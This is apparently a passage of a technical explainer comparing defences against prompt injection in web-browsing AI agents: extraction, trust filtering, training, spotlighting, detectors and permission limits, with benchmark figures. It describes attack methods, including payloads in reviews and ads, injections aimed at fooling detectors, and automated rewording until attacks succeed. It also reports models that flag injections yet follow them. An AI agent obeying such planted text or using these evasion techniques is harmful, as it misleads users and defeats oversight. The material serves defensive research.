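A developer can also combine relevance and trust. *Prismata* (Villa, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates one method with a shop page that contains listings, reviews and adverts. One model is given only the user's task and selects the sources the task requires: the site's developer, its users, outside sellers or advertisers. Another model labels each part of the page by source, working inwards from the outermost element. When it reaches a heading such as "Reviews", it labels everything below as user content without reading it. Software then removes content from sources the task doesn't need. The agent can read what remains but can't click or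 type in it.

A further check determines which buttons the task requires. It examines only each button and the elements that enclose it, so a payload elsewhere on the page can't influence the result. In a sample of 5,664 pages, only 1.2% of the untrusted elements enclosed anything an agent could click or fill in.

On WebArena, with GPT-5.4 mini as the agent, the combined method cut the average ASR of three pop-up attacks from 85.5% to 0.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 26.6% of tasks with the combined method and 29.9% with no defence. The estimated cost of 20 tasks rose from $1.11 to $1.62.

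Villa and colleagues leave it to the shop's moderators to deal with persuasive fake reviews. The main model can also still see a review that the task requires, whereas masking would hide it. Choudhary and colleagues point out that an instruction in that review could still influence which of the permitted buttons the agent presses.

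## How does extraction compare with defences in the model?

Any filter has to let through the text the user's task requires, and that text may contain an injection. Model-side defences deal with what gets through. Developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions, warn it about them, or have a second model look for them. These defences can stop a payload in the middle of an article, which extraction can't. But they all depend on a model handling the payload's wording correctly, and an attacker can keep rewording it until the model fails.

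### Ranking instructions by source

A model's input comes in labelled parts: the developer's system prompt, the user's messages, and the results of any tools the model has called, such as a fetched web page. Developers train the model to rank these parts by authority. They give it conversations in which a tool result contains an instruction that conflicts with the user's request, and reward it for carrying out the request and treating the instruction as ordinary text.

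This training relies on the labels. Suppose a sentence in the hiking club's news instructs AI agents to recommend a certain boot shop. If the agent fetches the page with a tool, the sentence arrives labelled as a tool result. If the user copies the news into the chat, it arrives inside the user's message, and only its wording suggests that the user didn't write it.

Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 5.5 resists injections in web pages and tool results at least as well as its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, but is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in pasted text. Digital Matters found no figure for how much resistance to instructions in pasted text declined.

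This matters for extraction because a simple program may fetch a page, extract the article and put the text in the same message as the user's question. Claude Code's page reader similarly combined page text and instructions. Such a message probably looks to the model much like one in which the user pasted the article. The developer can avoid the problem by returning the extracted text as a tool result.

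### Warnings and markers

Developers who can't retrain a model can still warn it in the prompt, for example that web pages may contain instructions it should not follow. They can also mark the untrusted text. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft combines strengthened system prompts with a marking technique called spotlighting. One version puts markers at the start and end of the untrusted text. Another replaces the spaces between words with an unusual character, which marks every word as untrusted.

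Software can apply spotlighting to an extracted article as easily as to a full page, but spotlighting usually marks all of the page's text the same way.

The benefit of a warning depends heavily on the model. With only a warning, GPT-4.1 still followed most of the pop-up attacks in the FocusAgent tests, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed none.

### What the developers report

Anthropic reports that its recent models do very well on injection tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, shows the model performing about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported. On a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan, Opus 5.5 tied with Claude Fable 5.1 for the lowest attack success rate of any model tested. The earlier *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, described Mythos 5.1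 as Anthropic's most robust model on an external injection benchmark. These results predate Fable 5.2, which Anthropic launched on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

The Decoder reports that attackers who had 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. It also reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 more in injection resistance than in any other area of agent safety.

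Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% at 95% confidence.

How much such figures mean also depends on how many attempts the attacker had and whether extra safeguards, such as a detector, were protecting the model. Results that Anthropic and VentureBeat report for two older models show how much difference these two factors make.

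| Model and test | Attempts | ASR, model alone | ASR with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, using a browser | 100 per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

The Opus 4.6 figures also show that repeated attempts are not independent. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 78.6%, and 200 would almost always have succeeded. Some scenarios must have been much easier to attack than others.

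Other evidence suggests that injection remains a problem for every developer. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of attacks on office tasks, reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor knows of no other benchmark that has succeeded against that model. PromptArmor is a security company, so it has a commercial interest in showing that such attacks work.

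### Detectors

A detector reads the page and decides whether it contains an injection. If it finds one, software can block the page, ask the user what to do or cut out the suspicious passage. The detector can be a general-purpose model prompted for the task or a small model trained only for detection.

Chen and colleagues compared these options in the BrowseSafe++ evaluation. They gave 16 general-purpose or ready-made models 18,350 test pages, half with an injection and half without. They also trained their own detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, which has 0.8 billion parameters. The training data consisted of 29,500 pairs, each with an attacked page and a clean copy of the same page. Training minimized this quantity:

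$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{BCE}(f(x^+), 1) + \text{BCE}(f(x^-), 0)\right] + 0.75 \times \text{Softplus}\left(0.5 - f(x^+) + f(x^-)\right)$$

Here *x*⁺ is the attacked page, *x*⁻ is its clean copy and *f* is the detector's score. The binary cross-entropy (BCE) terms penalize wrong or uncertain verdicts on each page separately. The Softplus term adds a penalty that grows when the attacked page's score isn't at least 0.5 above its clean copy's. Because the two pages have the same topic and layout, the detector can't reduce this penalty by learning that certain topics are suspicious.

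BrowseSafe-Guard divides each page it checks into overlapping 512-token chunks and uses the highest chunk score, so a long page can't dilute the effect of a short payload.

The table shows results for HTML and Markdown. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks detected.

| Detector | F1, HTML | F1, Markdown | False alarms, HTML | False alarms, Markdown |
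|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.3 | 93.3 | 1.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.6 | 91.3 | 14.3% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.9 | 90.1 | 22.7% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.2 | 89.5 | 25.3% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.5 | 84.9 | 4.0% | 3.8% |

The small trained detector had the highest F1 score in both formats. It costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models. Opus 5.5 raised few false alarms, but it missed about a fifth of the attacks in the HTML pages it classified. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify a quarter or more of the pages, including 18% of the clean HTML pages, so a system that treated refusals as alarms would block many harmless pages.

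False alarms would be a bigger problem on the open web than in this test, where half the pages contained an injection. Khodayari and colleagues found one affected page in about 124,000 on the open web. At that rate, a detector with a 1.35% false-alarm rate would flag about 1,700 harmless pages for every real injection, and one with GPT-6 Astra's rate would flag nearly 18,000. The true numbers might be lower, because ordinary pages may look less suspicious than the clean test pages, which were copies of pages that had attracted an injection or discussed AI tools. But a developer who blocks every flagged page would probably still lose far more harmless pages than hostile ones.

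### Detection on unfamiliar pages

BrowseSafe-Guard's test pages came from the same collection process as its training pages, which probably made them easier to classify. In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the detector from the earlier BrowseSafe project on pages they had built. It raised no false alarms but detected only 19.4% of the attacks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a prompt, detected 96.5% of them, with false alarms on about 4% of the clean pages. The newer BrowseSafe-Guard might do better, but a high score on one collection of pages is weak evidence of how well it would do on another.

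Cao and colleagues designed their own detector, also called WARD, to cope with unfamiliar pages and with attackers who target the detector itself. It reads both the HTML and a screenshot, and they trained it in three stages:

1. They trained it on about 177,600 examples, using pages from 709 web addresses and ten imitation platforms, such as email and social media sites.
2. They added 10,500 attacks that also contained text aimed at the detector, such as a request to ignore suspicious content, and the same number of harmless examples.
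3. They had another model write new attacks and learn from its failures. A third model discarded unrealistic attempts, and WARD then trained on the attacks it had missed.

The WARD paper reports nearly perfect detection on benchmarks outside the training data, with few false alarms. WARD runs alongside the agent's model, so it adds no delay if it finishes before the agent acts.

The second stage addresses the risk that a payload's claims will lead a detector to classify a page as safe. Rule-based extractors mostly don't have this weakness because they count words and links without interpreting what the text says.

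WARD's training data also shows where the two defences overlap. One part has attacks in footers, banners, badges, notifications and pop-ups, much of which an extractor would discard. The other part has attacks in posts, comments, emails and product descriptions. These are often the main content, so the agent would depend on the detector or its own training to resist those attacks.

Detectors also differ in which forms of a page they can read. Cao and colleagues classify WebSentinel, another detector for web agents, as text-based and therefore unable to find an injection that appears only in a screenshot. This limit would not matter for an agent that reads only extracted text. They also list WebSentinel among the detectors that cost more to run because they depend on large models.

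### Recognizing an injection and following it anyway

A model that can detect injections may still follow them. Chen and colleagues ran 15 of the models through two separate tests. In one, the model classified a page. In the other, it received the page as a tool result while acting as a browser agent that could open addresses, send email, submit forms and save notes. Across all the models, the agent followed an injection in 11,035 cases. In 74% of those cases, the same model had flagged the page in the classification test.

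| Model | Pages on which it flagged the injection and also followed it |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 12.7% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 6.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.6% |

The test's design probably explains much of the apparent conflict between the Claude figures and Anthropic's own results. The agent had instructions to finish the job without asking for confirmation, and the user's last message asked it to do everything that needed doing, which a model could take as permission to follow instructions on the page. Any movement towards the injected instruction also counted as a successful attack, including a change of tone or a failed tool call. When the team required the attack to achieve its full goal, the original injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 on only 2% of tasks.

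Developers could still use the gap between detecting and resisting injections by calling the same model a second time and asking only whether the page contains an injection. This could catch some attacks that the model would otherwise follow, but it would add another pass over the page and the false alarms shown in the detector table.

### Replayed and adapted attacks

Most of the figures so far come from fixed attacks. A determined attacker can test a payload, see why it failed and revise it. Chen and colleagues automated this process on 1,024 tasks:

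1. Software set up a test environment with the page, the agent's tools and invented private data, and defined what would count as success.
2. The agent attempted the user's task with the original injection on the page.
3. If the attack failed, one model studied the agent's run to find out why, and another revised the injection's wording, formatting or position. It could not change the task or the rest of the page.
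4. The process continued until the attack succeeded or reached 64 attempts.

The table's last two columns separate attacks meant only to change the agent's answer from those meant to change something in the environment, for example by getting the agent to send a message.

| Agent's model | Original injection | After adaptation | Adapted, change the answer | Adapted, change the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
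| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

The average attack success rate rose from about 2% to 78.79%. GPT-5.5 had the best result against the original injections but did much worse than Sonnet 5 against the adapted ones, so a test with fixed attacks can rank models in the wrong order.

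The attacker in the experiment has more information than most real attackers, since the revising models could use information from the agent's run. But a real attacker can often rent the same model, build a similar agent and test payloads privately. The table also leaves out the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, which may resist adapted attacks better.

An attacker usually has to move the payload to get past an extractor. Someone who controls only an advertising slot may be unable to do that, however many times they try. Defences in the model don't create a comparable barrier, because a better-worded payload in the same slot can still succeed.

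### Should detection come before or after extraction?

BrowseSafe-Guard does noticeably worse on Markdown than on HTML, although the test pages contain the full injection in both formats. This suggests that converting a page to Markdown before scanning it could weaken detection.

The effect is clearer at the detector's stricter setting, where the false-alarm rates are almost equal (0.83% on HTML and 0.88% on Markdown) and the F1 scores are 98.2 and 90.6, respectively. Since half the pages contain an injection, these figures imply that the detector misses just under 3% of attacks on HTML and about 16% on Markdown.

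The first section's invented example shows what this could mean for the order of the two steps. In that example, an extractor let through 23 of 100 payloads when most were in boilerplate, and 95 when all were in the main content. The table combines those numbers with the detector's miss rates, using Markdown as a stand-in for extracted text.

| Order | Payloads left, most in boilerplate | Payloads left, all in main content |
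|---|---|---|
| Extract, then scan the extracted text | about 4 | about 16 |
| Scan the HTML, no extraction | about 3 | about 3 |
| Scan the HTML, then extract | fewer than 1 | about 3 |

In this example, extracting first leaves more payloads than not extracting at all. The calculation is rough because it assumes the detector finds payloads equally well in boilerplate and in articles. The Markdown in the test also still contained the menus and footers, so the test didn't measure how well the detector performs on an extracted article.

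The result also depends on the detector. GPT-6 Astra missed 3% to 4% of attacks in both formats, so for that model the order would hardly matter. BrowseSafe-Guard may rely on HTML signs of hidden text that disappear in Markdown. It could also have learned to recognize traces the team left when inserting the injections. If so, its advantage on HTML would be smaller on real pages.

Scanning after extraction has practical advantages. Extracted text is shorter, and BrowseSafe-Guard took 81 milliseconds to scan a page in Markdown, compared with 213 in HTML. Another detector in the evaluation, Jev 1.13, couldn't process about 12% of the HTML pages, mostly because they were too long, but handled 99.9% of the Markdown ones. A detector that scans the HTML may also block a page because of an old prank in a code comment that the extractor would have removed, so the agent loses the whole article without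 becoming any safer.

A developer could get most of both benefits by scanning the HTML, recording which text triggered the alarm, and blocking the page only if some of that text survives extraction. This works with an extractor that selects text, because it leaves the words unchanged. If the extractor generates text, the developer needs to scan its output separately.

Scanning several formats can also catch more attacks. The open model GPT-OSS 20B detected 73.7% of attacks in its best single format and 87.7% in at least one of the three text formats. False alarms would also add up across formats.

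### The defences side by side

The table compares extraction with the two main kinds of model-side defence. The figures for adaptive attacks come from the BrowseSafe++ evaluation.

| | Main-content extraction | Training and warnings | Separate detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it assumes | the payload is outside the main content | the model can tell the user's instructions from the page's | injections differ recognizably from harmless text |
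| Attackers it stops best | those who can write only in boilerplate | those with familiar or crude wording, anywhere on the page | those whose payloads resemble its training examples |
| Adaptive attacks | fails if the attacker can write in the article | 31% to 95% succeed within 64 attempts | 84% succeed with a detector, 94% without it |
| Harm to ordinary use | loses useful text, especially on forums and shop pages | some refusals and excessive suspicion | blocks 1% to 7% of clean pages if trained, 4% to 28% with a prompted frontier model |
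| Running cost | low for fixed rules, and it shortens the model's input | almost none after training | $0.18 to $181 per 1,000 pages |
| Exhaustive testing | possible for fixed rules on known page templates | not possible | not possible |

The last row shows extraction's clearest advantage. A rule-based extractor always produces the same output from the same page. For a site with a few templates, a developer can put a test sentence in every carrier, see which copies survive extraction, and then vary the sentence's length and links. The developer would have to repeat the test whenever a template changed, and could not test the whole web this way.

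No such list of cases exists for a model, because an attacker can word an instruction in an unlimited number of ways, so a developer can only test a sample. Extractors that use a language model to label blocks share some of this uncertainty.

### Why failure rates do not multiply

If a detector misses 5% of injections and the model follows 4%, it is tempting to conclude that only 0.2% will succeed against both. The correct formula is

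$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{detector misses}) \times P(\text{model obeys} \mid \text{detector misses})$$

The last term is the chance that the model follows an injection that the detector has missed. It equals the ordinary compliance rate only if the two failures are independent. But reading like a normal part of the page may help an injection both evade the detector and get the model to follow it.

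Chen and colleagues tested BrowseSafe-Guard by placing it in front of an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and replacing every flagged page with a notice that the page was blocked.

| Attack | No detector | Predicted by multiplying | Measured with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original injection | 4.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Up to 8 attempts | 78.9% | 4.3% | 60.4% |
| Up to 64 attempts | 93.6% | 5.1% | 84.2% |

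Each prediction is the second column's value multiplied by 5.47%, the share of original injection pages that the detector let through. Even without adaptation, the measured rate is about six times the prediction. Some of that excess may come from attacks that aimed only to disrupt the task, since blocking the page can also disrupt it.

The prediction fails completely when the attacker adapts, because the attacker keeps searching for a payload that defeats both defences. The 5.47% applies to the original injections, not to the revised ones. Of the 862 attacks that succeeded within 64 attempts, 848 used a page that the detector had let through.

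The detector still raised the average number of attempts an attack took from 9.7 to 17.0, so it could stop an attacker who has only a few chances before someone notices. It also reduced the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 97.9% to 91.2%.

The same problem arises when one of the layers is an extractor. Suppose the extractor removes 77% of the payloads, mostly old pranks in footers and code comments. If the model would have ignored nearly all of these, removing them prevents far fewer than 77% of the successful attacks. The payloads left in the article may be the better-written ones, which are also harder for a detector to find.

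However, extraction fails for a different reason from the model-side defences, so it complements them better than a second detector with similar training would. Rewording a payload can defeat both a detector and a model, but it does not move the payload out of an advertising slot. To measure the combined benefit, researchers would need to let attackers change both the wording and the position of a payload, limited to what each attacker could really edit. The guarded agent in the BrowseSafe++ evaluation read full pages in Markdown, and the combined defences in OpenRAG-Soc used a sanitizer, so neither experiment measures what an extractor would add.

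### Limits on what the agent may do

If an injection gets past every filter and the model obeys it, limits on the agent's permissions can still contain the damage. An agent that only needs to summarize pages can run without access to email or payments. An agent that needs those tools can require the user's approval before it sends a message or spends money.

Software can also restrict what an agent does with information according to where it came from. PYMNTS describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses information-flow control to prevent injections by fixed rules. Such systems generally label data from untrusted sources and track what the data influences. One might let an agent read a stranger's review but block it from using that review to choose an email recipient. The rule applies even if the payload completely misleads the model.

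These controls are more reliable than checking whether the agent completes the user's task. In the test with BrowseSafe-Guard, 194 attacks changed something in the environment, and in 182 of them the agent also completed the task. The user would have received the expected result and might not have noticed anything wrong.

Permission limits do little to protect a reading agent when the attacker only wants to change its answer. In the same test, 91.3% of the attacks with only this aim succeeded despite the detector. An attack that produces a false product recommendation doesn't need access to email or payments, since the user may act on the recommendation without the agent's help.
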